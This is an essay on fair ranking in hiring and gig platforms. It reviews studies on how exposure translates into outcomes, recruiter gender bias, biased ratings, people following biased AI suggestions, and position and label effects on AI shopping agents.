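Suppose the fair coin gives the male and female engineers an average exposure of 0.55 each. If recruiters contact 80% of the men they look at but only 72% of equally suitable women, the men get 0.44 contacts per search and the women get 0.40. The women hear from 10% fewer recruiters, even though both groups get the same exposure.

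Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, make this gap between exposure and its results their first criticism of the field. In their example, three red workers and three blue workers appear in the lists of two employers. Each list has three places, which get 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. The first employer sees a red worker followed by two blue ones, and the second sees a blue worker followed by two red ones, so each group has a total exposure of 1.0. But the second employer discriminates against blue workers, so he skips the one in first place and treats the two red workers as if they were first and second. The red workers then get 1.5 units of useful attention and the blue workers 0.4, but a test that compares the groups' exposure still passes.

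### Choosing from a balanced shortlist

People discount candidates like this more often for some jobs than for others. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed each of over 4,900 online workers eight invented profiles from one of 14 occupations and asked them to pick four people to recommend to a friend. They assigned names and pronouns at random, so the same surgeon was Robert for some participants and Mary for others, and they shuffled the order of the profiles. Each set of eight had two, four or six women.

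From a list of four men and four women, unbiased participants would pick women half the time. In ten of the 14 occupations, the share of women picked was close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. Women got 50% of the picks for plumbers and 53% for software engineers, although they are 3.5% of US plumbers and 19% of US software engineers. When the list had two or six women, the share of women picked for software engineers also followed the share on the list.

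In the other four occupations, women made up 60% of the candidates picked for obstetrician-gynaecologist, 58% for nanny, 47% for urologist and 45% for dermatologist. Of the 100 people who saw a balanced list of obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 picked four women, while chance would produce one or two. Female participants favoured female candidates for this job whatever the mix on the list.

The average can also hide bias. In some occupations, men's and women's preferences leaned in opposite directions and cancelled out, but a candidate whose profile reaches only one recruiter may still face that recruiter's bias. With 100 people per list, each percentage has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the study could have missed small preferences. Choosing a doctor for a friend is also different from hiring one, since a patient may have good reasons to want a woman.

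### Choosing from a reordered list

Peng and colleagues shuffled their lists, so they tested the effect of who was on the list, not the effect of the order. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested the order using DetGreedy, the method behind LinkedIn's reordering. Each of 1,079 online workers played an employer hiring for moving help, event staffing and shopping. For each job, they saw seven men and three women, all real workers from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit shown under new names, and chose four in order of preference.

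Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, in which the women were mostly near the bottom. Others saw a random order, or a DetGreedy list with a target of 42% women, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women, who made up 30% of every list.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: DetGreedy | All four choices: TaskRabbit | All four choices: random | All four choices: DetGreedy |
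|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

Reordering helped women in all three jobs, mainly by making them the first choice more often. That is a large effect for an employer hiring one person, but a shortlist of four gains only 0.1 to 0.2 women on average. Random order alone produced between half and two thirds of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from undoing TaskRabbit's order.

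Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well in jobs where employers persistently prefer one gender, such as moving. Their own figures don't really support this, because the gain from fair ranking was largest for moving. Women were chosen least often for moving jobs under every ranking, but they also started from the lowest point there.

The workers' records made a clearer difference. The researchers used three sets of ten workers, and paired each set with each job:

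- In one set, the men had completed far more tasks. DetGreedy gave the women 31% of the exposure, by the logarithmic curve, but they got only 18% to 26% of the choices.
- In another, the women's records were slightly better than the men's. They already got over 40% of the choices under TaskRabbit's order, and reordering changed this by between −2 and +4 points.
- In the third, almost nobody had a record, and TaskRabbit had put all three women at the bottom. Reordering raised their share by 5 to 10 points.

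Extra exposure therefore helped most when the ranking was holding the women back, and not their records.

The researchers tested the assumption behind exposure most directly with lists in which they reversed every gender, so that three men had the places and records that had belonged to the three women. With TaskRabbit's order, these men got 26.2% of all choices for moving, compared with 23.3% for the women, but 25.4% for event staffing, compared with 29.9% for the women. In a regression, being a man also helped more for moving than for event staffing. The same place and record therefore brought men and women different shares of the choices, and which gender got more depended on the job.

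Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real recruiters. The participants had read that an algorithm ranked the workers partly by how likely they were to do the job well, so they had reason to trust the order. A recruiter who knows that the site has adjusted the order for gender might trust it less. Some participants also had their own fairness rules. A few chose from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced workers a chance, and some admitted to favouring one gender in one job and making up for it in the next.

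### Ratings, effort and the next list

Each choice also affects later rankings. Patro and colleagues point out that early clicks and sales raise a candidate's estimated relevance, which brings more exposure and sales. A rule that divides attention fairly today may come too late for a candidate who got few clicks or sales at the start.

Ratings can carry a bias forward in the same way. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, built a mathematical model of a site where customers hire from 40 service providers, half of them from a marginalised group. Each provider chooses whether to work hard and tends to copy others who earn more. After each job, the customer leaves a good or bad rating, which replaces the provider's previous one. Customers sometimes, say 15% of the time, give a bad rating to a provider from the marginalised group who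 worked hard.

If everybody works hard, all 20 providers in the dominant group have a good rating at any moment, but only about 17 in the marginalised group do. A page of 20 well-rated providers then shows about nine from the marginalised group instead of ten. If the site first reserves three places for well-rated members of that group and fills the other 17 from the remaining well-rated providers, it shows ten. In the simulations, three was also the best number of places to reserve at this level of bias, and the best number rose to nine at a bias of 50%.

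Customers lose almost nothing from reserved places, because the providers who move up work as hard as the ones they replace. Without reserved places, showing more well-rated providers makes customers more likely to get good service, but beyond a certain point it also cuts demand for the marginalised group.

The bias can also change how people work. In one simulation with a bias of 30%, the site guaranteed well-rated providers only five of the ten places on a page. The dominant group kept working hard, but the marginalised group mostly stopped doing so, probably because a good rating was too hard to keep and earned them too little. Ratings that were unfair at first had become roughly accurate, so an auditor who arrived then would find that the group did give worse service. When the site filled all ten places with well-rated providers, both groups worked hard.

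A site that misjudges the bias can reserve too many or too few places, and fairness drops quickly on either side of the best number. Even so, when the site had only a vague idea of the bias, reserving some places worked better than reserving none. The model assumes that customers can't see which group a provider belongs to, so these results fit sites where bias enters through ratings better than sites like the simulated TaskRabbit, where it enters when people choose.

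Candidates can also exploit a fairness rule. Patro and colleagues describe two providers with two items each, on a site that gives every item an equal share of showings. If the providers were employers and the items were job adverts, each employer would get half the showings. An employer that posted a copy of one advert would then have three of the five adverts and get 60%. Guaranteeing showings to each employer instead of each advert would stop this, unless an employer opened a second account.

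### Which matches are worth making

Exposure also doesn't account for competition between applicants for the same vacancy. Suppose a site has 100 job seekers and ten vacancies, each job seeker applies to the vacancy at the top of her list, and each has a 10% chance of being suitable for any given vacancy. If the site spreads them evenly, every vacancy gets ten applicants and has a 65% chance of finding someone suitable, so the site fills six or seven vacancies on average. If it sends all 100 to the same vacancy, it fills only one. The usual formula for viewer utility gives both plans the same score because it leaves out this competition.

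In their live test on the job site Wantedly Visit, Ute and colleagues boosted neglected job seekers. The site's old ranking counted every match equally, but some matches may be worth more than others. Giving a match to someone who has none instead of someone who has six leaves the total unchanged, but could keep the person with none on the site.

The gains in retention and matches were small enough to be due to chance. Ute and colleagues suggest that the extra matches, if real, might come from recruiters no longer concentrating on the same people.

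The test looked at whether the site's actions affected who left, but the researchers didn't check whether the boosted job seekers got more attention, messages or matches. The link between matches and staying is also only a correlation. People who are losing interest in a site may answer fewer messages and so get fewer matches, in which case giving them more exposure wouldn't keep them.

### When an AI makes a suggestion

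A recruiter may now see an AI's recommendation as well as a ranked list. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status jobs with help from simulated AI models, some of which favoured certain races. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants with no AI or a neutral one chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

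HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants followed the AI's suggestions when its bias was moderate, in either direction. When the bias was severe, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. An attention curve based on place would not predict this, because a suggestion can point to any place on the list. Even if a site gave two groups equal exposure, one could still get nearly all the jobs.

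In a survey cited by HCAMag, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. That review offers little protection if the reviewer agrees with the tool nine times out of ten. But the experiment is probably close to the worst case. The researchers chose how biased the simulated models were, and because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. People might resist a suggestion that passed over an obviously better applicant.

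### When the viewer is an AI agent

Some viewers are now AI agents that read the list and choose on a person's behalf. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked three AI models to buy one. They randomised the products' positions and varied prices, ratings and labels. The products were items such as staplers and toothpaste, but an agent that shortlists job applicants also has to compare entries on a page and choose between them.

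Based on the paper's estimates, the table shows how often each model would choose the product in each place if all eight were identical. The first four places are the top row of products. For comparison, the first line of the table divides choices according to the logarithmic curve. The last column applies the same percentages to eight equally good job applicants, alternating between men and women and starting with a man.

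| Viewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve | 25% | 16% | 13% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% | 43% |

All three models favoured the top row, but the best place in it differed by model, so the same list would favour women with one model and men with another. The pattern also changed when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list. First place then did best with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and third place did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

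Newer models have replaced these three, so the exact percentages are out of date, and sites can expect this to keep happening. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top one. A platform that had carefully measured its viewers' attention would have had to measure it again after this routine update.

A fixed curve is also the wrong way to describe an agent. With people, a low weight means that few of them look, so an excellent candidate in twentieth place may lose to weaker ones because nobody sees her. These agents saw all eight products, and place worked more like a bonus that a better product could overcome. By the paper's estimates, an extra half star of rating would outweigh the gap between the best and worst places for all three models. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation study, assumes that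 place matters eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. If hiring agents behave like the shopping agents, strong candidates would lose less from a low rank than they do with human recruiters. Place would matter most between nearly equal candidates, such as the six engineers, for whom fairness in ranking also matters most.

Labels also affected what agents chose. A product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time was chosen 20% to 43% of the time with an "Overall Pick" label, and 8% or 9% of the time with a "Sponsored" label. Sellers can gain by tailoring descriptions to the model. When an AI rewrote one product's description, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Job applicants can tailor their CVs in the same way, which gives an advantage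 to those who know which model will read them.

Agents could also concentrate choices on fewer candidates. In some product categories, the models never bought certain brands. Human recruiters disagree with one another, which gives an unusual applicant some chance of finding one who likes her. If many employers used the same model, they could all reject her for the same reason.

If a site tosses a coin to decide whether a man or a woman goes first, each group has every place half the time, so equally good men and women each get half of the choices from each of the four viewers in the table. Proportional exposure is less robust, because the site has to know the attention curve to work out the right odds.

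### What a platform can answer for

Yu and Saint-Jacques reply to the criticism that fair ranking stops at exposure. They distinguish an opportunity, such as a place on a list or a notification, from an outcome, such as a reply or a job. A platform fully controls the opportunities it gives out, but it can't guarantee outcomes that depend on what other people decide. They therefore don't count recruiters' bias as unfairness in the algorithm.

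This is a fair way to assign blame, since the employer who skips the blue worker is responsible for that choice. But besides the order, a platform also decides what a profile shows, whether an AI's suggestion appears beside it and how ratings affect the score. It can't dictate who gets messages and interviews, but it can record who does. LinkedIn's InstaJob already did something like this, since the score it predicted depended on whether the application got a recruiter's attention.

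Patro and colleagues want platforms and researchers to simulate the long-term effects of a fairness rule and to involve the people affected in assessing its impact. They say outsiders lack the data for this. Public datasets rarely record changes to a page's layout, the adverts around the results or how candidates responded over time.

Judging a site only by outcomes can also mislead. In the example with red and blue workers, the site could send all three blue workers to the fair employer and all three red ones to the employer who discriminates. Each group would then get 1.0 units of useful attention. Outcomes would be equal, as would total exposure. But the site would have kept the prejudiced employer from ever seeing a blue worker. Checking exposure separately for each employer would reveal this.
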